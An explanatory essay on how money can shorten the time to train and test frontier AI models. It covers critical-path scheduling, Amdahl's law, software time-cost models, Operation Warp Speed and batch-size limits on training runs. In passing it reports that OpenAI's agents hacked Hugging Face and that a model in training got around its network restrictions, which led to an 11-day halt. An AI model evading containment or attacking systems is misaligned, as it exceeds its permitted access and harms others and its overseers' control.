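# How far spending can shorten the time to train and test frontier AI models

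## The steps from idea to release, and three ways money can shorten them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models, using very large numbers of specialised chips and a big technical staff over many months. A company with more money can rent more chips, hire more researchers and run more AI agents (programs in which a model carries out long tasks, such as writing and testing code, with little supervision). The time this saves is less obvious, because some steps cannot begin until others have ended.

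Time here means calendar time, the days from start to finish, which is easy to confuse with the amount of work. A training run on 10,000 chips for 30 days uses 7.2 million chip-hours. A run on 20,000 chips for 15 days uses the same number of chip-hours but takes 15 fewer days.

### From chips to release

A laboratory first needs chips. It may already own them, rent them, or order them and wait for delivery, a power supply and a building. The lead time is the delay between committing the money and being able to use the equipment.

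The next step is research experiments, in which researchers train many small models to find out which data, designs and settings to use in the large run. An experiment can't start until chips are free and someone has written its code, and often not until an earlier experiment has produced a result. This step also includes a lot of other work. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, an essay on how fast AI research could go, lists collecting and cleaning data, designing evaluations and doing informal "vibe checks".

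Pretraining is the large training run. The model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection as the training program makes small corrections to its weights, the adjustable numbers that make up the model. Each correction is called an optimisation step and can start only after the previous one has finished. The run cannot start until research has produced the recipe and enough chips are free at once.

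Reinforcement learning starts from the pretrained model. The model attempts tasks such as mathematics or programming problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. One complete attempt is called a rollout, and an update can't be made until the rollouts it uses are finished.

Safety and capability testing requires a trained model. Staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, measure what the model can do, including how it could help an attacker, and whether it follows its instructions. The company waits for their findings before releasing the model. In September 2026, OpenAI delayed a model named GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to its head of safety systems, quoted in the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). When a model passes, engineers load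 it onto the servers that customers use and the company opens access.

Real projects don't follow these steps so neatly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, internal deployment (employees use the model for practical work) and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. Testing therefore happens more than once, and the company acknowledges that its requirements slow its releases.

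A serial step cannot start until an earlier one has finished. Parallel work is work that several people or chips can divide and do at the same time. Most of the stages above contain both. A laboratory can run a hundred small experiments at once, but an experiment based on their results has to wait for them.

Some of the waiting is the laboratory's own choice. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents hacked another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller-scale training and evaluations to see how the models behaved. OpenAI could technically have started the large run alongside the small ones. Engineers have long done the same on building sites. *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959) points out that even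 if two jobs could technically run together, the planner must put one after the other if one is a safety hazard to the other.

### The longest chain

An invented schedule makes the arithmetic easier to follow. None of its figures describes a real model.

| Step | Duration (invented) | Runs from month to month |
|---|---|---|
| Research experiments | 6 months | 0 to 6 |
| Pretraining | 3 months | 6 to 9 |
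| Reinforcement learning | 1.5 months | 9 to 10.5 |
| Testing | 1 month | 10.5 to 11.5 |
| Release | 0.5 months | 11.5 to 12 |

The critical path of a project is its longest chain of serial steps, and it sets the shortest possible duration. If the laboratory already has its chips, the schedule has only one chain, which takes twelve months. Suppose instead that it must order chips for pretraining on the first day. If delivery takes four months, the chips arrive two months before they are needed, and paying the supplier to hurry saves no time. If delivery takes nine months, pretraining cannot begin until month 9, the project takes fifteen months, and the critical path includes the delivery. Paying the supplier to hurry can then save up to three months, while hiring more researchers to finish the experiments early saves no time.

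Kelley and Walker turned this reasoning into a procedure, which they tested at the chemical company DuPont. The planner lists every job, including deliveries and even the authorisation of funds, with its duration and the jobs that must precede it. A job can start once all its predecessors have finished, so one pass through the list gives each job's earliest start and the project's earliest completion. A second pass, backwards from the end, gives the latest time each job can finish without delaying the project. A job is critical if it needs all the time between its earliest start and its latest finish.

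Each job also has a normal duration, at which it costs least, and a crash duration, the shortest possible. Schedule compression means finishing sooner than the cheapest schedule would, at extra cost. Kelley and Walker start with every job at its normal duration, shorten whichever critical jobs cost least per day saved, and repeat. As the project gets shorter, more jobs become critical and the cheap savings run out. The result is a time-cost curve, which shows how cost changes with completion time. In their model, each further day saved costs at least as much as the one before. In the AI schedule, if saving a week of pretraining cost $5 million and saving a week of research cost $20 million (invented prices again), the laboratory would shorten pretraining first, and turn to research only once pretraining had reached its crash duration.

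In their first live test, the plan for a $10 million chemical plant with 393 jobs, shortening the schedule added surprisingly little cost. The computed schedule was two months shorter than the official estimate at no extra cost. Cutting a further two months would have added only 1% to the variable direct cost, because only about a tenth of the jobs were critical and the rest did not need to be hurried. But DuPont did not build the plant to this schedule, so the savings are calculations, and their paper suggests that the two free months may reflect errors or padding in the original estimate. The example applies only partly to AI. Where nearly every step lies on one chain, as in the invented schedule, few steps have slack, so fewer months should be available at little extra cost.

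### Side by side, faster, or earlier

The most familiar way to buy speed is to add units that work in parallel, such as more chips on a run or more researchers on separate experiments. If the work divides perfectly and the laboratory rents its chips by the hour, this costs nothing extra, as with the 7.2 million chip-hours above. In practice the units interfere with each other. Kelley and Walker mention a job with ten men available but room for only five. Amdahl (1967), then a computer designer at IBM, estimated that two processors sharing one memory would need about 2.2 times the hardware of one and do about 1.8 times the work, making the hardware for each unit of work about 22% more expensive. In pretraining, more chips also save little time beyond a certain amount of data per optimisation step.

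Faster units shorten even serial steps. A chip that completes each optimisation step in half the time halves the length of a run, even though the steps still come one after another. An AI agent that writes an experiment's code in an hour, where an engineer would need a day, similarly shortens the coding part of a chain of experiments. But money can buy this speed only if the faster unit exists and somebody sells it.

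The third way is to start a step before the previous one has finished. Evaluators can test a checkpoint, an intermediate version of a model that is still in training. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which relays a Financial Times report, a former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI maintained that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Both can be right about different models. Overlap also allows longer assessments. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that in November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements giving four outside assessors access to checkpoints, and that one of them, Apollo Research, is to have six people working inside the company for four months. If a release had to wait for such an assessment, starting it after training would add four months, while running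 it alongside training might add nothing.

Overlapping steps can waste chip time. Suppose the laboratory in the invented schedule begins pretraining at month 5, using its current recipe, and estimates a 30% chance that the last month of research will overturn that recipe. In seven cases out of ten it saves a month, and in the other three it throws away a month of chip time and starts again at month 6, when it would have started anyway. The average saving is 0.7 months, and the laboratory risks money but not delay, provided the research itself did not need the chips. Testing a checkpoint early is riskier, because the final model may behave differently. If it does and nobody repeats the tests, the laboratory saves time but knows less about the model it releases.

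### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's 1967 paper on computers reported that about 40% of the instructions in ordinary use went on housekeeping, the moving and organising of data, which appeared to be sequential. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve that share, but that cutting it by two-thirds was highly improbable. Even then, the whole machine could run only five to seven times faster, however many processors shared the rest of the work. He concluded that effort spent on parallel speed is wasted unless sequential speed improves by nearly as much.

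The paper contains no equations, but the rule that now carries his name is short:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

Here s is the serial share, the fraction of the original time that the extra spending cannot shorten, and n is the factor by which the rest goes faster. As n grows, the speed-up approaches 1/s but never exceeds it. For the invented twelve-month schedule, the speed-up depends heavily on the value chosen for s.

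| What money cannot shorten | s | Total if the rest goes 2 times faster | 10 times faster | Without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and release | 0.125 | 6.75 months | 2.55 months | 1.5 months |
| Testing, release and half of research | 0.375 | 8.25 months | 5.25 months | 4.5 months |
| Everything except pretraining | 0.75 | 10.5 months | 9.3 months | 9 months |

In the middle row, doubling the speed of the compressible work saves 3.75 months. Going from twice to ten times as fast saves another three months, and any further speedup can save at most about three weeks more. The bottom row shows a laboratory that spends only on the big run. Its pretraining time falls from three months to nine days, but the project still takes more than nine months.

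The formula holds the amount of work fixed, but laboratories with more chips often choose to train a larger model. If a company's budget grows tenfold and its training runs stay just as long, it may have spent the money on a better model rather than on getting one sooner.

The other caution is that s, the serial share, can change if people work differently. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* applies the law to AI 2027, a forecast in which AI systems speed up AI research by factors of 25, 250 and eventually 2,000. By the formula, a factor of 25 requires a serial share below 4%, and a factor of 2,000 requires one below 0.05%. The essay doubts that every small activity in a laboratory can be sped up that much. The forecasters had already replied to this kind of objection. If running experiments takes half of researchers' time and gets no faster, the law allows a speed-up of at most two,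 but they argued that a system that chose much better experiments would need fewer of them, so progress could more than double. I think this reply is sound, because the formula assumes a fixed amount of work and running fewer experiments reduces it, but it doesn't show that better choices could make up for every slow activity at once. In the comments, the essay's author conceded that his use of the law rested mainly on a misunderstanding of how broadly the forecasters had defined their milestones.

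### Where the time stops falling

A time floor is the shortest calendar time that remains however much is spent. How firm it is depends on where it comes from.

Physics sets a minimum training time that no amount of money can reduce, though it can be very short. Light travels 300 metres in a microsecond, enough to cross a 150-metre hall of chips and return. If a training run had a million optimisation steps and each needed a thousand such round trips in sequence, the travel alone would take about seventeen minutes. Real equipment needs far longer, because its chips also have to calculate and fetch numbers from memory. Current technology sets this longer minimum, so no budget can reduce it this year, though better chips may do so next year.

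A rule can also set a minimum time. If a developer must hold a model for testing for a fixed number of days before a given use, hiring more testers does not shorten the wait. Many existing rules instead set a condition the developer must meet. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* forbids the company from deploying a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and sets no number of days. When OpenAI tightened its standards in August 2026, its vice president Amelia Glaese said that researchers could not proceed with their workloads until the training runs met the requirements, however long that took, as Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports. Money can shorten this kind of wait, since more engineers and chips may produce the required evidence sooner, but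 it can fail to if the evidence turns out badly.

### A release every two months

A company's release cadence, the interval between successive releases, can be much shorter than the time any one model takes. If the laboratory in the invented schedule starts a new project every two months, the first model appears at month 12, the next at month 14, and so on, although each takes twelve months from first experiment to release. From month 10 onward, six projects are under way at any moment, three of them in research.

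Computing capacity limits how often a laboratory can release newly pretrained models. With releases two months apart and pretraining three months long, two pretraining runs overlap half the time, so the laboratory needs enough chips for both. If it can manage only one run at a time, it cannot release a newly pretrained model more often than every three months. A second set of chips removes that limit but does not make any single model arrive sooner. A laboratory can also shorten a project to three months in this schedule by reusing a pretrained model and repeating only reinforcement learning, testing and release.

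A halt affects the two measures differently. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training got around its network restrictions on 20 September 2026. If such a stop froze all six projects in the invented sequence, each would arrive 11 days late, but only one interval between releases would grow, and releases would then continue every two months.

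Frequent releases are therefore weak evidence of how fast a new idea can reach the public. An idea that enters the research stage of one project at month 2 comes out at month 14, however many other models appear in between. The projects can overlap this much only while they are independent. If each project needed the previous one's trained model, for example to generate its training data, it would have to wait for that training to finish, and the projects could overlap less.

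## What it cost to hurry projects in other industries

There are few direct estimates of what it costs to finish a frontier model a week sooner, but other industries have a longer record. Engineers and economists have estimated how cost varies with completion time for software, new industrial products and factories, and in 2020 the US government paid to speed up vaccines under contracts whose dates and amounts are known. Software is the closest of these to AI research, since much of an AI lab's work is writing and debugging code.

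### Adding people to a late project

Fred Brooks managed the development of OS/360, an operating system for IBM's large computers. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) he concluded that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". Wikipedia's *Brooks's law* gives one reason, which is that newcomers need time to learn the project before they become productive, and someone has to teach them. Larger teams also spend more of their time keeping each other informed. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk, so ten people make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. The Jargon File's *Brooks's Law* states that the expected gain grows with the number of programmers, while the effort of coordinating and merging their work grows with the square of that number.

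Whether adding people speeds up a project can depend on when they join. In a hypothetical case, ten programmers have three months of work left when their manager adds five more people. In the first month the newcomers produce nothing and each takes up half of a colleague's time, so the team does 7.5 person-months of work instead of ten. The fifteen people then do the remaining 22.5 person-months in a month and a half, and the project finishes half a month early. If the five join when only one month of work is left, the team again does 7.5 person-months in the first month and finishes about five days late. This arithmetic ignores the time spent on coordination, although the number of pairs of people who might need to coordinate rises from 45 to 105.

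Brooks himself called the law an "outrageous oversimplification". He based it on his experience as a manager, not on measurements, and it offers little evidence about a laboratory that hires people well before it needs them.

### What two software models charge for haste

Barry Boehm, a software engineer, published a cost model called COCOMO in 1981. It estimates a project's effort in person-months from the size of the program and factors such as the team's experience, then derives a nominal schedule from that effort. In the revised model, COCOMO II, finishing in 85% of the nominal time raises the estimated effort by 14%, and finishing in 75% raises it by 43% (USC Center for Software Engineering, 2000). The extra effort goes into removing risks early in the project and doing more testing and documentation in parallel later.

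For a project that would nominally take twelve months and cost $10 million, all of it for labour, saving the first 1.8 months costs $1.4 million, or about $0.8 million a month. Saving the next 1.2 months costs $2.9 million, or $2.4 million a month.

Larry Putnam, whose company QSM sells estimating software, proposed a much higher price. Working from US Army projects, he arrived at an equation that QSM's *Familiar Metric Management* gives as

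size = process productivity × effort^(1/3) × time^(4/3)

If the program and the team's productivity stay the same, the product of the last two terms is also constant. Cubing that product gives effort × time⁴, so effort is inversely proportional to the fourth power of time. Other models use the same form with different exponents, according to an article in Communications of the ACM. The choice of exponent makes a large difference, as the table shows.

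| Schedule | COCOMO 1981 | COCOMO II | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% shorter | 1.08 × effort | 1.14 × effort | 1.92 × effort |
| 25% shorter | 1.23 × effort | 1.43 × effort | 3.16 × effort |

Under Putnam's equation, finishing a project in three-quarters of the time takes 3.16 times as much work, so a manager needs more than four times as many people. Putnam and Thayer add that a longer schedule brings savings only when an organisation plans it from the start, not when a project slips.

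Putnam claimed that some 400 systems confirmed his equation, but the later checks are weak. In 1984 QSM searched its database of 750 projects and found an average exponent of about 3.6 across five groups. Samuel Conte, a computer scientist, and his co-authors pointed out that QSM had sorted the projects by process productivity, which it had calculated from the fourth-power law, so the test was circular. QSM accepted the criticism and repeated the analysis with projects sorted by team size. For programs of about 100,000 lines, teams that peaked at 20 or more people used 178 person-months and took 8.9 months, while teams of five or fewer used 24.5 person-months and took 9.1 months.

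QSM regards this as evidence for a strong trade-off, with an exponent probably between three and five, but the figures don't support that range. Under the fourth-power law, 7.3 times the effort should have cut the schedule from 9.1 months to about 5.5, but the large teams saved about six days. The figures also don't prove that extra people are useless, because managers may have given the large teams harder programs of the same length.

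COCOMO's penalties have had a better test. In *Effect of Schedule Compression on Project Effort*, Yang, Chen and colleagues divided each project's actual effort by the effort that COCOMO II predicts without any penalty for haste. In the 161 projects behind the model, the median ratio for the most compressed group was 1.94, well above the official penalty of 1.43. In a later set of 192 projects, which partly overlapped with the first, it was 1.62. But those groups contained only 12 and 13 projects, and the people who reported the data judged for themselves how compressed each schedule was. A project that went badly for other reasons may have seemed hurried to them in hindsight.

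In *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), Boehm also put the practical limit of schedule compression at about 75% of the nominal schedule. QSM likewise maintains that each project has a minimum development time, however many people work on it. Yang and colleagues' data cast some doubt on the 75% figure. Of 99 projects whose staff reported a nominal schedule, 19 took less than 77% of the time that COCOMO II predicted. The staff may have been too used to pressure to notice it. But nine of the 99 took more than one and a half times the predicted time, so much of the spread may be estimation error. Either way, the model's predictions are too imprecise for a manager to treat 75% of the predicted time as the minimum.

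The relationship between a project's effort and its length has held up better. QSM reports that projects completed this century typically took a number of months equal to 2.0 times the cube root of their effort in person-months. Putnam's multiplier in 1978 was 2.15 and Boehm's was 2.5. A project with eight times the work therefore tends to take twice as long, with four times the staff. Tools that halved the work would shorten a typical project by only about a fifth if managers kept following this pattern. The pattern reflects how managers usually staff projects, and a manager in a hurry could choose differently.

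### Five prototypes at once

In research, more than in ordinary software, it is hard to know beforehand which approach will work. The economist F. M. Scherer began studying time-cost curves in the early 1960s, when he and Merton Peck were working on weapons development. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) lists three ways to save time: assign more talent, start later tests before earlier ones have yielded everything useful, or back several approaches at once. The wartime atomic bomb project backed several approaches. In May 1942 its managers were supporting five methods of producing the explosive material, each at an expected cost of about $100 million, and they carried four into production.

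Scherer works through an example that Richard Nelson, another economist, published in 1961. An air force wants a new fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months, and tests then show whether the design is good or poor. Each design has a 40% chance of being good. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months, while a poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months. If the air force builds n prototypes at once, the chance that at least one is good is 1 − 0.6ⁿ. The rest of the table follows from these assumptions.

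| Prototypes | Chance of a good design | Expected time | Expected cost | Price of each further month saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 58.0 months | $90.0 million | – |
| 2 | 64% | 50.8 months | $88.0 million | none (cost falls) |
| 3 | 78% | 46.5 months | $90.8 million | $0.6 million |
| 4 | 87% | 43.9 months | $96.5 million | $2.2 million |
| 5 | 92% | 42.3 months | $103.9 million | $4.8 million |

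The second prototype saves more than seven months, and the fifth saves about a month and a half. Adding more prototypes cannot bring the total below 40 months, because even a good design needs 20 months of testing and 20 months of further work.

Scherer points out that the second prototype seems to save time at no extra cost only because Nelson left out an alternative. The air force could build one prototype and start a second only if the first proved poor. With up to three prototypes built one after another in this way, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million and the expected time rises to 65.7 months. Compared with that plan, building two prototypes at once saves about 15 months and costs $7.6 million more.

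Two of Scherer's other findings matter for research laboratories. First, waiting for an experiment's result becomes more attractive when finishing that experiment improves the odds of the next, although speed still costs money. Second, a short wait brings most of the benefit. In a model where each trial had a 1% chance of success, spreading the trials over two years was much more profitable than running them all in the first year, but a third or fourth year added little profit.

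All of this is calculated from assumed odds, and not everyone who ran such projects believed that finishing sooner cost more. Scherer recalls that General Bernard Schriever, who headed the US Air Force's ballistic missile programme, insisted that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. Schriever had a point about slow projects, because staff and buildings have to be paid for as long as the work continues. On Scherer's own curve, too, the slowest projects cost more than slightly faster ones.

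In *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision* (1971), Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues studied 29 product innovations at actual companies. They analysed what determines the elasticity of cost with respect to time, meaning the percentage by which cost rises when the schedule shrinks by 1%. (COCOMO II implies an elasticity of roughly one for the first 15% of compression.) They also compared the projects' actual durations with the most profitable ones, though this comparison is only as reliable as the managers' estimates it uses. David Teece's *Time-Cost Tradeoffs* (1977) estimated curves for 20 manufacturing plants that companies built abroad with American technology. Elasticities were higher for large projects and for technology that nobody had yet used commercially. Frontier models are large and new, so if the pattern carries over, hurrying them should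 cost proportionally more than hurrying routine work.

### Operation Warp Speed

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020, with almost $10 billion from Congress and a goal of 300 million doses of Covid-19 vaccine by January 2021. The program backed six vaccines, two on each of three technologies, much as the air force in Nelson's example would have built several prototypes.

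The government also paid for production to overlap with trials. A manufacturer normally waits for trial results before spending heavily on production, because a failed vaccine leaves it with worthless stock. The government took over most of that risk. In July 2020 it promised $1.6 billion to Novavax and up to $2.1 billion to Sanofi and GSK. In August, while Moderna was still enrolling volunteers for its main trial, the government agreed to pay it about $1.5 billion for 100 million doses, on top of up to $955 million for development. Companies equipped factories and made doses as the trials ran, and the first shipments left Pfizer's plant two days after the vaccine's authorisation. Some of the funded vaccines were still late. Sanofi and GSK's vaccine produced too weak an immune response in older people and fell about a year behind, and Novavax's did not receive US authorisation until July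 2022.

Money had less effect on the length of the trials. Moderna and Pfizer both began their main trials on 27 July 2020. Moderna's volunteers took two doses 28 days apart, and its main analysis counted only illnesses that began at least 14 days after the second, so no volunteer could count as a case for the first six weeks. The investigators then had to wait for the 151 cases their plan called for, among about 30,000 volunteers, half of whom received a placebo. At a hypothetical rate of 0.5% a month, the 15,000 people on placebo would have produced 75 cases a month, and the wait would have been about two months. Twice as many volunteers would have halved that wait but not shortened the first six weeks. Infections surged that autumn, and the final analysis had 196 cases.

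In guidance issued in October 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration also called for a median follow-up of at least two months after the last dose, so that side effects had time to appear. A company could start the follow-up sooner by enrolling people faster, but it could not shorten the two months by spending more. Pfizer received authorisation on 11 December, 137 days after its main trial began, and Moderna received it a week later.

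It is hard to say how much of this speed came from the programme's spending. Pfizer finished first even though it took no development money from the programme, only a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses. Both vaccines also drew on years of earlier research. The spending probably sped up supply more than authorisation, but the US Government Accountability Office counted only about 64 million doses released by the end of January 2021, roughly a fifth of the goal.

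### How well the comparison fits AI

Newcomers delay a project so much in Brooks's account because each has to learn it separately. A lab can copy an AI agent's weights and its notes on a project a thousand times for almost nothing, although every running copy still needs chips. The delay from teaching newcomers therefore mostly disappears, but coordination still takes time because agents that change the same code must reconcile their changes.

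Copying also weakens the case for parallel attempts. Nelson's table assumes that each prototype succeeds or fails independently, and Scherer warns that a single organisation may favour the same broad approach in all its trials. Copies of one AI model are likely to share blind spots. Suppose that five attempts all succeed or fail together half the time and are independent the other half. The chance of at least one success is then 66%, compared with 92% for five independent attempts and 64% for two.

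COCOMO's penalties may apply to writing a laboratory's code, but they are a poor guide to pretraining because, up to a point, it is far easier to divide pretraining among chips than programming among people.

Testing a model can be faster than testing a vaccine. Moderna's investigators had to wait for infections, while model evaluators can deliberately provoke the failures they are looking for and run thousands of tests at once. Failures that appear only after long use would still take time to find, and a mandatory waiting period would add a fixed delay, as the regulator's two months did.

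Overlapping the stages of a project should also be less wasteful in AI than it was with vaccines. A laboratory that builds a data centre before settling its training recipe takes the same kind of risk as a company that equips a factory before its vaccine trial ends. If the vaccine fails, the doses already made are worthless, but a laboratory that abandons a training run can use the same chips for the next one.

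## Mathematical models of a single training run

Pretraining is the stage that extra chips shorten most directly. The length of a run is the number of optimisation steps multiplied by the time each step takes. More chips can reduce both numbers, but each has a minimum. Published formulas give rough estimates of these minimums and of the cost of getting near them.

### How thousands of chips share a step

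A language model is a stack of layers, around a hundred in a large model, and most of its weights are in large tables of numbers called matrices. In each optimisation step, the chips take a batch of training text, cut into tokens (words or parts of words), and pass it forward through the layers to get the model's predictions. They measure the error of those predictions, called the loss, and then work backwards through the layers to calculate the gradient, which gives the direction to change each weight to reduce the loss. The program then updates the weights. The next step can't start until this update is done, because its gradient depends on the new weights. Within a step, the layers must also be computed in order, because each one uses the output of the layer before it. The rest of the work can be done in parallel, and engineers divide it in three main ways.

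In data parallelism, each group of chips holds its own copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. Before each update, the groups combine their gradients so that every copy changes in the same way. They need to do this only once per optimisation step, but each group must receive about two numbers for every weight in the model.

Tensor parallelism splits the work inside a layer across chips. Most of that work is matrix multiplication, and each chip takes one block of a matrix. The chips must then combine their partial results after every one or two multiplications. No other method needs such frequent communication, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a research summary published in 2024. Engineers at that time used tensor parallelism only between chips with very fast links, such as the eight in a single server.

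Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a different set of layers, and the groups process the batch in sequence. If the whole batch moved through together, only one group would be working at a time, so engineers cut the batch into smaller pieces. With p groups and m pieces, a simple schedule leaves each group idle for (p − 1)/(p − 1 + m) of the time. That is 47% with eight groups and eight pieces, and 11% with eight groups and 56 pieces. A newer schedule eliminates the idle time, provided there are about twice as many pieces as groups.

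Large runs combine these methods. Falcon-180B's training run, for example, used 64-way data parallelism, 8-way pipeline parallelism and 8-way tensor parallelism, for a total of 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 chips. Data and pipeline parallelism both divide the batch, so a larger batch can be spread over more chips. Whether the extra chips save any time depends on how much the larger batch improves each step.

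### Gradient noise and the useful size of a batch

A batch is a sample of the training data, so its gradient is only an estimate of the gradient over all the data. In a small batch, the estimate is mostly noise. A larger batch averages out some of the noise, much as a larger opinion poll has a smaller margin of error, so the training program can take a longer step in a more reliable direction. Once the estimate is accurate, adding more examples to the batch hardly improves the step.

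McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this intuition into a formula. If the program moves the weights by a step of size ε, the expected change in the loss is approximately

change in loss = −εg + ½ε²(c + n/B)

Here g is the squared length of the true gradient, c measures how sharply the loss curves in that direction, n measures the noise in a single example's gradient, and B is the number of examples in the batch. The best step size is g/(c + n/B), and with it

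improvement = largest possible improvement / (1 + (n/c)/B)

The ratio n/c is the gradient noise scale. A step with a batch of that size makes half as much progress as a noiseless step would. Doubling B nearly doubles the progress per step when B is much smaller than the noise scale, but mostly wastes the extra chips when B is much larger.

The trade-off between time and compute follows in a few lines. Suppose that a model would need Smin steps if the gradient contained no noise. With batches of size B it needs more steps, and the number of examples it processes, E, is the number of steps, S, times the batch size:

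S = Smin × (1 + noise scale/B)

E = B × S = Smin × (B + noise scale)

As the batch shrinks towards nothing, E falls towards Smin × noise scale. This is the smallest number of examples that can train the model to the chosen standard, Emin, so the noise scale must equal Emin/Smin. Dividing the first equation by Smin and the second by Emin then gives

S/Smin − 1 = noise scale/B

E/Emin − 1 = B/noise scale

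The right-hand sides are reciprocals, so their product is one:

(S/Smin − 1)(E/Emin − 1) = 1

McCandlish and colleagues define the critical batch size as Emin/Smin, the minimum number of examples divided by the minimum number of steps. A training run at this batch size uses twice the minimum of each. Every example needs the same amount of arithmetic, so compute is proportional to E, the number of examples processed.

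Putting a price on the run turns the formula into a time-cost curve. The table below uses a hypothetical run that takes 100 days and costs $100 million at the critical batch size. The developer adds chips in proportion to the batch size, so each step takes the same time in every row.

| Batch, relative to critical | Steps | Compute | Length | Cost | Price of each further day saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
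| 0.5 | 3 × Smin | 1.5 × Emin | 150 days | $75 million | – |
| 1 | 2 × Smin | 2 × Emin | 100 days | $100 million | $0.5 million |
| 2 | 1.5 × Smin | 3 × Emin | 75 days | $150 million | $2 million |
| 10 | 1.1 × Smin | 11 × Emin | 55 days | $550 million | $20 million |
| 100 | 1.01 × Smin | 101 × Emin | 50.5 days | $5,050 million | $1,000 million |

Increasing the batch size from the critical value to ten times that value cuts the number of steps by 45%, but requires ten times as many chips and 5.5 times as much compute. Enlarging the batch cannot shorten this run to less than 50 days, whatever the budget.

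A developer training at the critical batch size needs 50% more compute to shorten the run by 25%, which is close to the 43% increase that COCOMO II estimates for the same compression of a software project. At a tenth of the critical size, halving the length of the run adds only 11% to the compute. A company that already trains near the critical size can therefore no longer shorten its runs much without a large increase in compute.

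McCandlish and colleagues say their derivation relies on "many unfounded assumptions". It treats each step in isolation, although the best single step is not always the best for the whole run, and it assumes that the developer has found the ideal step size for every batch. They tested the result by training models at many batch sizes, searching for the best step size each time, on tasks from recognising handwritten digits to playing Atari games. The curve fitted well in most cases, but the noise scale, which a developer can measure during a run with little extra computation, predicted the critical batch size only to within about a factor of ten. Their language model was also tiny by present standards, and they estimated Smin by fitting the curve, since nobody can train with an infinite batch. The last row of the table is therefore much less certain than the second or third.

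The noise scale usually grows at least tenfold during a run, because the true gradient shrinks as the model improves while the noise stays about the same. Developers can start with small batches and enlarge them later, but in theory this gains little. For one image-recognition task, McCandlish and colleagues calculated that the right side of the trade-off equation would fall from 1 to 24/25, though the measured gains were sometimes larger.

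*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that the critical batch size for language models depended almost entirely on the loss. Its formula implies that a model with a 10% lower loss can use batches about 65% larger. Better models need more computation, but developers can also do more of it in parallel.

### When chips wait for data

The price table is based on the assumption that a step takes the same time however many chips share it. This assumption fails in very large clusters, because chips have to move numbers as well as multiply them. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates the scale at which this begins to matter. It measures the size of a run in FLOP, the total number of additions and multiplications the run performs.

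Some of the data movement happens inside each chip. Multiplying two square matrices with d rows takes about 2d³ operations, but the chip needs to read and write only about 3d² numbers. If engineers split the work so finely that d halves, each chip has an eighth of the arithmetic but a quarter of the data movement. On Nvidia's H100, the leading chip for AI training in 2024, once d falls below about 900, the chip spends most of its time waiting for data from its memory.

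Chips also exchange results over links with a fixed capacity. As a developer spreads the same model and batch over more chips, each chip has less arithmetic to do, but the amount it must communicate falls more slowly. This lowers utilisation, the fraction of a chip's top speed that goes into useful arithmetic.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month training runs, using a program to search for the best way to divide each one. With H100s, utilisation fell below 80% of what a single chip can sustain once a run exceeded about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Runs above about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP could not finish in three months with any number of chips. The paper's abstract rounds these limits to 10²⁸ and 10³¹, while its detailed results and Epoch AI's web summary give the higher figures. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models of 2024, took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or one five-hundredth of the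 first limit.

Between the two limits, extra chips still save time, but each one contributes less. The paper suggests that utilisation might fall with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. Halving the length of a run would then take 2.5 to 2.8 times as many chips and between 26% and 41% more chip-hours. Enlarging the batch beyond its critical size is less efficient, since it can never halve the number of steps. A developer who wants to shorten a run should therefore raise the batch to roughly its critical size first, then split the work of each step across more chips.

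Faster chips do not necessarily raise the first limit. In the simulations, the limit is 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP for the A100, slightly higher than for its successor, the H100. The H100 multiplies much faster than the A100, but its memory and links did not speed up as much, so it starts waiting for data at a smaller training scale. A faster chip would still finish a small run earlier.

Latency causes the second limit. Every matrix multiplication has a fixed delay for starting the operation and passing on the result, however little arithmetic it involves. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured about 4.5 microseconds on an A100 and allowed 9 microseconds in total, including the network delay. Buying more network links increases bandwidth but does not make a signal arrive sooner. Once these delays take up the whole training step, adding chips does not shorten it.

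Several assumptions lie behind both limits:

- The developer follows the Chinchilla rule, a 2022 result by Hoffmann and colleagues, and trains on about 20 tokens for every weight in the model.
- Each batch has about 4 million tokens and the model has about 100 layers. In larger models both numbers grow, but the authors expect the effects roughly to cancel.
- Chips never fail, and the network behaves ideally. Real clusters would do worse.
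- Training still proceeds by sequential optimisation steps.

The formulas square most of these quantities, which magnifies small errors in them. The paper describes its limits as accurate only to within a factor of ten or a hundred.

### From the largest run to the shortest

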